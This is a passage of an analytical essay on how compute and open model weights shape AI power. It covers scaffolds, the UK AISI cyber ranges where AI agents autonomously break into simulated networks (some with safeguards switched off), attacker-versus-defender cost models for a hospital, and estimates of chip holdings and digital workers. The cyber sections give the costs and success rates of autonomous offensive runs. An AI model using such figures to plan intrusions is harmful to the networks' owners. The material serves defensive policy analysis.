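There is a good case that know-how will not protect anyone for long. Outsiders nearly matched DeepSeek's serving system in about two months, and AMD's improvements became public within weeks of its engineers writing them. A scaffold is mostly text and ordinary code. Once somebody discovers that an agent should be told to stop and report its difficulties, everyone else can add that instruction in a minute. Developers may also no longer need to build scaffolds from scratch if models can organise their own work.

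Rodionov tested that last possibility and found it had not happened yet. His general agent did worse on ARC-AGI-3 than one with a scaffold designed for those games, even with GPT-5.6-sol, the newest model he used. The specialised scaffold told the agent how to organise its attempts and when to restart a game, but contained no extra rules or solutions. When Rodionov moved only the restart decision into a script, the general agent closed 34 to 60 per cent of the gap. The agent already had instructions for restarting but did not follow them reliably enough.

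Newer models seem to need less help. In the maze tests, giving agents seven practice mazes before the real one lowered scores with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.6-sol, it raised scores at one level of reasoning effort and had mixed effects at a higher one. Rodionov also cites earlier work by Bandel and colleagues, who tried five scaffolds with five models. In their comparison of closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in results than the choice of scaffold. This supports the quality view, since publishing weights gives people the model, which matters more than the scaffold.

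Judgement is mostly what remains hard to copy. Documentation covers the serving engines, their recommended settings and the code of many scaffolds, but a hospital still has to work out which settings suit its own mix of requests, and whether an odd answer comes from the model, the engine or a badly scanned record. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. They also discovered, only after paying for the runs, that one published scaffold contained examples from the benchmark used to test it. They found this by using a language model to review the agents' logs, so software can do some of this monitoring.

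Small holders have an advantage in some of this judgement. The hospital's staff know its records far better than an outside company does, and nobody has published a scaffold for those records. But finding out what works also takes experiments. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. At that price, trying 100 versions of a scaffold costs $80,000, a significant expense for the university group but a negligible one for the company, which can also keep the best version to itself.

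Staff are also a fixed cost. If a reliable service needs five engineers at $200,000 a year each, an invented but plausible figure, they cost $1 million a year whether they look after eight chips or 80,000. That would be several times the price of the university group's server. Better models could reduce the cost by diagnosing faults and tuning the serving engine, and every holder would have that help because the weights are public.

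This would not necessarily narrow the gap between large and small holders. Skill has sometimes let a smaller organisation make up for having fewer chips. Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, say that careful joint design of hardware and software let them train V3 on 2,048 chips while larger companies were building clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands. If a free model could do that kind of engineering for anyone, a badly run company with a million chips would gain more than a small team that already had the skill.

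## Cyber tests of attackers and defenders with the same model

Researchers have measured the effect of a bigger budget more carefully in computer security than in any other contest. Attackers and defenders can download the same weights and search the same programs for the same flaws, and a break-in either works or fails. But most of the tests involve only an attacker, so the defender's chances have to be inferred.

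### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used two. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to attack completely. The other imitates an industrial control system and takes seven. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, at several token budgets.

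Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59 per cent. The gains followed the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added a similar number of steps, and they had not levelled off at 100 million. Getting these gains took no particular skill from the person running the model. Better models made a bigger difference. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps on the company range, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. The best single run reached 22 steps. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

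In the formula from the earlier worked example, a gain of 59 per cent from ten times the compute corresponds to an exponent of about 0.2. Eighteen months of better models multiplied the number of steps by 5.8. To match that gain with GPT-4o, an attacker would need about 6,000 times as many tokens, even if every tenfold increase added another 59 per cent. The comparison is rough because some steps are much harder than others. But it suggests that a better model is a larger advantage than more compute, and that a developer who publishes strong weights gives that larger advantage away.

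Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected users in April 2026, was the first model to complete the company range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed the company range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company range in three of ten. As on AISI's other benchmarks, recent models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did.

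In July, an open model, Kimi K3, also completed the company range. AISI tested it jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) confirmed that it completed the range in one of ten attempts with 100 million tokens each. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, and 28.5 for the best American models. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, separately ran Kimi K3 on a harder set of tasks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it made progress on these tasks but completed none of them.

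After one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, an attacker who can pay for 22 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so a bigger budget makes a large difference for a model at this level.

It is worth less once a model succeeds every time. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and $429. The cheapest run reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra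 ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) cost about $50.

All three models are closed, but the costs show what would happen if weights this strong became public. Someone with a few hundred dollars could break into a network like this one, so a rival with 100 times as much money could hardly do better against it, but could attack 100 such networks.

The attackers had an easier job in this test because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or tokens, so those limits may explain part of the gap between the generations. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6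 Astra* found a similar jump on one of its own sets of attack scenarios, where average success rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent with GPT-6 Astra.

### What long runs cost

Whole networks are expensive to simulate, so AISI also uses narrower tasks that each test one skill. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each time the budget doubled, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points, so each further point took more tokens than the last.

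These budgets are high only by testers' standards. At the 50-million limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. A hospital could afford to attack its own systems this way every week, and a teenager with a downloaded model could afford to attack them just as often.

AISI and Irregular also looked at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at very small budgets, where almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again because long runs often continue after the model has made a fatal mistake. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, so it uses 40 million tokens per success in short runs and 167 million in long ones. An attacker who will take any victim therefore does better with many short attempts.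 One who wants a particular well-protected victim may need long runs, because short runs never solve some tasks.

### Security as proof of work

Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, concluded from AISI's first tests of Mythos that if a model keeps finding ways in for as long as somebody pays for tokens, a defender has to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. He compared this to proof of work in cryptocurrencies, where computers compete for a reward by doing more calculation than one another and cleverness doesn't help. He put the cost of one 100-million-token attempt with Mythos at $12,500, so AISI's ten attempts, three of which succeeded, would have cost $125,000.

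If he is right, publishing weights does little for a small defender, since the richer side wins anyway.

The $12,500 estimate is far above others for runs of similar length. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives advertised prices for three of the models below.

| Model | Tokens in the run | Cost of the run | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
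| Mythos Preview (Breunig) | 100 million | $12,500 | $125 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (median, harder range) | 73.1 million | $168 | $2.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | $85 | 85 cents |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 100 million | $46 | 46 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 100 million | $1.19 | about 1 cent |

Mythos costs more than most models, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Most of an agent's tokens are cached, and providers charge much less for those, but Breunig seems to have priced every token as new. His rule doesn't depend on the price, because cheaper tokens leave the ratio between the two budgets unchanged.

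His claim that the models showed no sign of diminishing returns is the weaker part of the argument. Progress had slowed a great deal by 100 million tokens, though it had not stopped. Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps with its first 10 million tokens, and at AISI's highest rate of gain the next 90 million would have added about six more. More tokens also took the models further along a route planted in The Last Ones, which is not evidence that a well-checked program contains an endless supply of undiscovered flaws.

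The evidence so far is mixed on whether flaws run out. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the EA Forum, reports that Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after other AI scanners had already found a dozen or more. Firefox, a much larger program, received fixes for 423 security flaws in April 2026, far more than usual, and 271 of those fixes came from Mythos. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had more than a thousand fixes in October alone, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Curl may have few flaws left that Mythos can find, but the large programs were evidently far from that point, and a stronger model may find more in curl too.

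### A hospital against a rival with 100 times its budget

Suppose a hospital uses a booking program with ten undiscovered flaws, any one of which would let an intruder in. The hospital and an attacker both search for flaws with the same open model, but the hospital has $1,000 to spend and the attacker has $100,000. The hospital searches first and fixes every flaw it finds, then the attacker searches for those that remain.

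If it costs c dollars on average to find a particular flaw, a search costing S dollars misses it with probability e^(−S/c). For a hospital that spends D and a rival that spends A,

chance that the hospital holds = [1 − e^(−D/c) × (1 − e^(−A/c))]^10

The table's last two columns show what happens if several hospitals that use the same program each put in $1,000 and share the repairs.

| Average cost of finding one flaw | One hospital ($1,000) | Ten hospitals ($10,000) | 100 hospitals ($100,000) |
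|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| $1,000 | 1% | over 99% | over 99% |
| $10,000 | practically zero | 1% | over 99% |
| $100,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 7% |
| $1 million | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| $10 million | 90% | 90% | 91% |

The hospital can defend itself without help against a rival with 100 times its budget when $1,000 is enough to find every flaw. A rival with a billion dollars would do no better, because no flaws would be left. To have a 95 per cent chance of removing all ten flaws, a defender needs to spend about 5.3 times the cost of finding one, however much the attacker spends. The hospital also usually stays secure when flaws are so expensive to find that even the rival will probably fail.

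Between those extremes the hospital loses, and here Breunig's rule is, if anything, too optimistic. When a flaw costs $100,000 to find, 100 hospitals that together match the rival's spending keep the rival out only 7 per cent of the time. Each side finds about 63 per cent of the flaws, but not exactly the same ones, and the rival needs only one that the hospitals missed.

These results depend on the hospital searching first. If both sides searched at the same time for a single flaw and the first to find it won, the hospital's chance of winning would be one in 101, as in Tullock's contest with m = 1.

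The table also suggests how the hospital's safety changes as open models improve. If a new model makes searching ten times cheaper for everyone, every flaw moves up a row. A lone hospital whose program has flaws that cost $10 million to find starts out 90 per cent safe. After one improvement it is 37 per cent safe, and after the second, third and fourth it is almost certain to lose. After the fifth it is over 99 per cent safe, although its rival has had the same model and 100 times its budget throughout. Anthropic predicted something similar when it restricted Mythos. It expected strong models to help defenders more than attackers eventually, but feared that attackers could gain first.

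Real programs contain both easy and hard flaws, and programmers add new ones with every release, so a defender may never reach the safe end of the table for every flaw.

### How the odds change outside the example

Defenders often have the source code, while an attacker may have to probe the running system from outside. XBOW, a company that tests software security with AI, found Mythos much better than earlier models at finding possible flaws, especially with source code. If having the code made each of the hospital's dollars five times as productive, its chance against flaws costing $1,000 each would rise from 1 per cent to 93 per cent. But hospitals buy most of their software from suppliers who keep the code to themselves, so the supplier has this advantage. With open-source software, the attacker can read the code too.

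Breunig points out that thousands of companies depend on the same open-source libraries, and if they spend tokens on securing them, a small user gets more protection than it could buy. He adds that a flaw in a popular library is worth more to attackers, who will spend more to find it. But few attackers will pay $100,000 for access that is worth $20,000 to them, so a hospital has to withstand only as much spending as an attacker thinks the break-in is worth. That may be much less than the attacker could afford.

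A software company can act first by searching a new program for flaws before anyone outside has seen it. Defenders of programs already in use have no such head start when someone publishes a stronger open model, because attackers can download it as soon as they can. But AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between the leading closed models and open models of similar cyber ability, so defenders who can pay for the closed models have roughly that long to prepare.

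The number of systems to protect matters more than any of this. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that rising inference costs could shift the balance towards attackers. Most automated security tools used to need little computing, so defenders could run them on every system they owned. The strongest AI needs much more, so defenders may be unable to afford it for every system, while an attacker can still afford it for the one it chooses.

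In the example, a hospital with $1,000 to protect 50 programs can spend $20 on each. It misses about 82 per cent of even the flaws that cost only $100 to find, and a rival that spends $100,000 on one program is almost certain to get in. Dividing a budget can also weaken an attacker. A criminal gang that spreads $100,000 over 1,000 hospitals has only $100 for each, so a small defender's main difficulty is an attacker that has singled it out.

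CNAS made its argument before any model had completed AISI's ranges, and inference for a given level of ability has since become cheap. The argument still applies to the cost of the strongest models at any given time.

Detection could help a small defender against an attacker with a bigger budget. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 paper on national AI capability, cites a remark by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in March that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that agents still left warning signs when they faced active defences. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and the hospital's staff notice one failed attempt in five and then shut the intruder out. The attacker's overall chance of getting in is then at most about 36 per cent, whatever the budget, because more attempts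 also give the staff more chances to notice. Staff have far fewer chances to notice a model that succeeds at the first attempt, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's unwatched network.

### Finding the same flaws with cheap models

A defender with many systems could search them all with a cheap model instead of searching a few with an expensive one. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, argues that this works. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its chief scientist, Fort, describes tests on two flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. AISLE gave the relevant code to eight cheaper models, most of them open. All eight spotted the first flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Only OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fully explained the subtler second one. Fort concludes that a company's advantage comes from the system around the model,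 and that many adequate models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

Critics objected that AISLE had done the hardest part for the models by picking out the right code from a very large program. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that for the second flaw the prompt also hinted at what to look for. Another security company, Semgrep, gave several open and closed models the whole files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. AISLE later found the first flaw again with cheap models, using its own software to narrow the search, but did not claim to have found the second. AISLE has a commercial interest in the conclusion that its kind of system matters more than the model.

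After a reader's question, AISLE showed six of the models both the faulty code and the repaired version, three times each. They recognised the fault in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code they reported a fault that had been fixed. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. In a program with 10,000 functions and ten real flaws, that rate would produce about 6,700 false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking them would take an engineer more than half a working year. Unless other software can filter out the false alarms, a small defender would spend far more on staff time than the cheap search saves on tokens.

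AISLE's working system seems to manage this. Fort reports more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 software projects, found with a range of models. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he replied that critics were confusing the small experiments with this system, and that the system had done better than Mythos on one heavily checked program. AISLE later based its case on public security advisories, which outsiders can check. The record is good evidence that skilled people can find serious flaws without the strongest model. It is weaker evidence that a hospital could do the same if it downloaded an open model but had nobody to build the system around it.

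### Why repairs lag behind

In the example, the hospital repairs every flaw at once. Suppose instead that suppliers have issued repairs for all ten flaws, and that the hospital has a 5 per cent chance of failing to install each one in time. Its chance of installing all ten in time is about 60 per cent. Attackers can also learn from a published repair where the flaw was.

Installing repairs quickly is difficult for reasons that more compute doesn't remove. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the view of Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, that an attacker's software can check whether a break-in worked. But defensive work "doesn't always have a clear success state", and a mistake can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Someone therefore has to consider each action and answer for it, so defenders cannot automate as freely as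 attackers. This fits AISI's wider finding that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work.

Some defensive work is easier to automate. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports a test in which the company's own small model, running on the defender's hardware, protected a system as well as a large cloud model did. It finished the first round of protection in three to five minutes, compared with four to fifteen for the cloud model.

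After the results of 1 December, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many cannot patch nearly that fast. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, expects that improvements at the largest companies will not reach organisations such as a small town's electricity co-operative, whose systems may go unpatched for years.

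Attacks in the autumn of 2026 are consistent with this. In early November, officials had seen record numbers of repairs but no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, so victims like these would have gained more from staff to deal with those weaknesses than from a bigger budget for finding unknown ones.

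## Who holds the computing power to run models

Some real companies resemble the one with a million chips in the running example. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each used the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025.

Epoch counts chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak 8-bit calculations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these calculations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

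### Owners, renters and users

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips as owned by the company that controls them, even when somebody else runs models on them. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little compute. They rent it from these companies and from specialists such as CoreWeave. Microsoft also rents some chips from smaller cloud companies for its own customers to use.

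The leading developers use much less computing power than those five companies own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody outside the industry knows how long new chips take to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by then. About 16 million were running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. Much of the rest probably served smaller developers, open models, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media.

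In September 2026 Epoch published separate estimates for five developers:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

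OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together account for about 3.5 million chips, or 22 to 30 per cent of those in operation, so the new data barely change the earlier estimate. All five account for about 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent if 16 million chips were running and 51 per cent if only 12 million were.

The leading AI developers' share of the world's compute is probably rising. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, an average of about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch's May article gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five.

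Many chips could therefore run open models, but small owners hold few of them. Owners other than the big five had 29 per cent, or about 5.8 million H100e, and that share includes xAI, CoreWeave and the Chinese technology companies.

The split between owners and users of computing power also creates a check on laboratories that doesn't depend on open weights. Amazon or Microsoft could restrain a laboratory by refusing it chips, much as the retail chains Galbraith described restrained manufacturers. But both have invested in laboratories they rent to, so they have a reason not to. Competitors also rent to each other. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips.

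A count in H100e also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast a model runs. Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) added both to Epoch's measurements. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold.

Holders of the newest hardware get most of that extra growth. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and measures how many agents a system can support at once per megawatt. According to the news site Forkast, Nvidia's GB300 racks supported 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each, about 20 times as many as the older H200. Nvidia reports up to 15 times the H200's output per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times on the larger Kimi K3. The H100e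 count therefore understates how fast the university group's old server falls behind.

### Ten times the compute, ten times the workers

Lennart Heim, who researches computing power and AI policy, applies the scale view to countries. He argues that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, and can therefore run about ten times as many AI workers even if the two countries' models are equally good. This follows if the models are also equally efficient, because each copy then needs the same amount of compute.

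Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, China, gives a rough test of the tenfold figure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements that the site has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The ratio of 14 to 1 is roughly consistent with Heim's argument, but it compares only two sites, and China may have spread its chips over a larger number of smaller ones.

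Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and Epoch's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that trade records for 2024 and 2025 are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia. At an assumed price of $40,000 for an H100 and its share of a server, $3 billion would buy 75,000 H100s, nearly enough to match Horinger.

Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in the same region to run models for its users. Epoch's projection for a Horinger building with the same chips implies that each has about half the computing power of an H100, so 160,000 of them would equal roughly 80,000 H100e. The installation schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

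Memory is Huawei's main difficulty. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. It also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap in new computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. The gap in capacity to run models could be smaller, perhaps much smaller by 2028, because running them depends so much on memory. These figures compare only the two suppliers' new chips, and Chinese companies also own many chips that Nvidia sold them.

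Other critics accept the count of chips but doubt that it decides much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that countries gained more from past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies than by inventing them first or dominating a leading industry. Narayanan (2026) makes a related point about jobs in *What will be left for us to work on?* He thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because people and organisations have to adapt before a new ability has much effect.

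Adoption would have to differ a great deal to cancel a tenfold lead in compute. If American organisations found useful work for only a tenth of their potential AI workers while Chinese ones used all of theirs, the two countries would be level. A smaller difference could be enough if each extra worker adds less than the one before. With the exponent of 0.7 from the worked example, ten times the compute yields five times the output, so China would match the United States if its organisations got five times as much value from each unit of output. Nobody has measured either number for a country.

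The United States' chips also belong to rival companies rather than a single holder. These companies have customers all over the world, who decide most of what the AI workers do. Heim's ratio describes what an American government could deploy if it took control of the chips, or what American companies could sell.

### From tokens to workers

In 2025 Epoch AI tried to turn OpenAI's chips into a number of "digital workers". It began with the tokens that OpenAI's models could process in a day, and estimated them in two ways:

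- OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e for running models. Epoch assumed that these chips did 5 to 30 per cent of their maximum arithmetic, or around 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model then, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
- ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, with a quarter as much again for business customers, this gives 20 trillion.

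Epoch combined these into a central estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens over eight hours, so Epoch equated its estimate to about 80 million workers.

A GPT-5 token may not be equivalent to a token of human thought, so Epoch also compared the two by finished work. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a working day. This lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

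Epoch estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of the range is 750 times the bottom, so the true number could be close to the workforce of a large company or that of a continent. Longer tasks would lower the estimate further. AISI's rounded figure of a billion tokens for a week's work implies 200 million a day. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would have supplied only 95,000 workers. AISI's count includes text that the model reads repeatedly, so the true number of workers for such tasks is probably higher.

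The estimate also covers only tasks that the models could already do. Seven million digital workers could not have replaced 7 million employees.

A year later, Epoch's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how many AI agents the world's hardware could run at once, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. Li and Bye started from the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers were due to ship from 2025 through 2027, because this memory limits AI chip production. They calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips it would supply and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

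With the most capable models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. Since an agent works 168 hours a week and an employee about 40, those hours would require roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. With the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

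An owner of chips can therefore run at least ten times as many agents by accepting a cheaper open model. However, Li and Bye's count is generous because it measures hours of work and not their quality. It also can't be compared directly with the 2025 figure of 7 million, which covered one company and counted tokens.

### Copies of one model, from a household to a laboratory

The same arithmetic can show what different holders could do with identical weights. DeepSeek-V3 is no longer among the best open models, but unusually good measurements of it are available. DeepSeek's figures for its live service imply about 50 copies per chip, each writing just over 20 tokens a second. The chips were H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s.

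The table below assumes that every holder uses all its chips to run the model, at 50 copies per H100e. The laboratory's compute comes from Epoch's estimate for OpenAI, and the other holdings are assumptions. The state's 10,000 H100e is close to the size of Alps, Switzerland's public supercomputer.

| Holder | Compute (H100e) | Copies | Laboratory's copies for each one of the holder's |
|---|---|---|---|
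| Household with a gaming graphics card | 0.3 | 15 | 5.8 million |
| University group with one server | 8 | 400 | 218,000 |
| University with a shared cluster | 500 | 25,000 | 3,500 |
| Mid-sized state | 10,000 | 500,000 | 174 |
| Leading laboratory | 1,743,000 | 87 million | 1 |

The method overstates how many copies the two smallest holders can run. A gaming card cannot hold the model on its own, and even the $10,000 machine that Zhao and colleagues describe runs one copy, not 15. A single server also does not get the 5.2-fold gain that LMSYS got by spreading the model's experts over many servers. Dividing by 5.2 leaves the university group with about 77 copies, fairly close to the 50 assumed earlier. The laboratory then has more than a million copies for each one the university group has.

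The laboratory's figure is also uncertain, since Epoch's range for OpenAI's compute allows for 63 million to 109 million copies. OpenAI used only about half its compute to serve models in 2025 and the rest for research and training, so it would have to stop that work to run all 87 million. A larger model would reduce the number of copies in every row. Epoch's estimates for GPT-5 imply that one H100e would produce about 460 tokens a second, enough for 23 copies instead of 50.

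None of this changes the order of the rows, and only very large errors would change the gap between them. If the state had three times the assumed compute and the laboratory had half its estimated amount, the laboratory would still have 29 times as many copies as the state.

The state's position looks better in absolute terms. A copy that runs all day at 20 tokens a second writes 1.7 million tokens, which by the METR comparison is the output of between 0.2 and 2 people. The state's 500,000 copies could do the work of 100,000 to a million people on tasks that suit them. The state could use them to read every contract its ministries sign and every set of accounts its companies file. But in a Tullock contest with m = 1, its chance of winning against the laboratory would be about 0.6 per cent.

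### Whether falling prices close the gap

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job 1,000 times too expensive for the university group would come within its budget in under three years.

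The price of computing itself fell only about a sixth as fast, so most of the saving must have come from better models and software. A holder of open weights can use both on old chips.

Buyers have not always benefited. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) gathered 21,024 advertised prices from 86 providers. The price of a given model fell by about 10 per cent a year. Adjusted for quality, the fall was about 52 per cent a year, still far slower than Roodman and Bye's. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

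The two studies cover different kinds of customer. Roodman and Bye follow one who keeps the same problem and switches to whichever model solves it most cheaply, as a hospital with a routine job might. Zhu's index follows the whole market, where many customers move to newer models that produce longer reasoning. Zhu's estimate of the annual price change is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimate by two thirds of its original size, though it hardly changed the ranking of models.

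The price of renting an AI chip for an hour has risen by about 30 per cent in 2026, according to Epoch's May article, which attributed the rise mainly to purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. A university with a fixed budget for renting chips therefore gets about 23 per cent fewer hours, although each hour does more. The worked example predicted this rise in price, because a better free model made people willing to pay more for compute.

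Cheaper inference lets large and small holders do more with the chips they already have, but the large holders also keep buying more. At the end of 2023 OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e, or 13,000 for each of the university group's eight. Two years later it had 218,000 for each. Over the same two years, the cost of a fixed task fell 169-fold at Roodman and Bye's rate. The group could do much that it couldn't before, but the ratio of OpenAI's computing power to its own had grown 17-fold. The lower cost matters more than the wider gap for fixed tasks, but less in contests.

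### Why capacity is not yet power

The 87 million copies are only potential workers, and employers might not want them all. In November 2026, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Running more copies of an agent may not be enough to meet that standard.

Agents also have to work together and with people. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that AI transforms an economy when agents pass certain thresholds of coordination, and that tests of single agents miss this. If they are right, the laboratory's lead in the number of copies it can run could give it little advantage until it crosses a threshold, and a large one after that. A smaller holder might see its rival's capacity grow for years without apparent harm and then have little time to react.

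Li and Bye are unsure whether there will be enough work for the coming hardware. If only a fifth of it served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Either customers find much more for agents to do, or prices fall, or many chips stand idle. Idle chips would help small holders, such as a university that owns eight chips, because owners will rent them out cheaply.

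## Pooling the computers of many small holders

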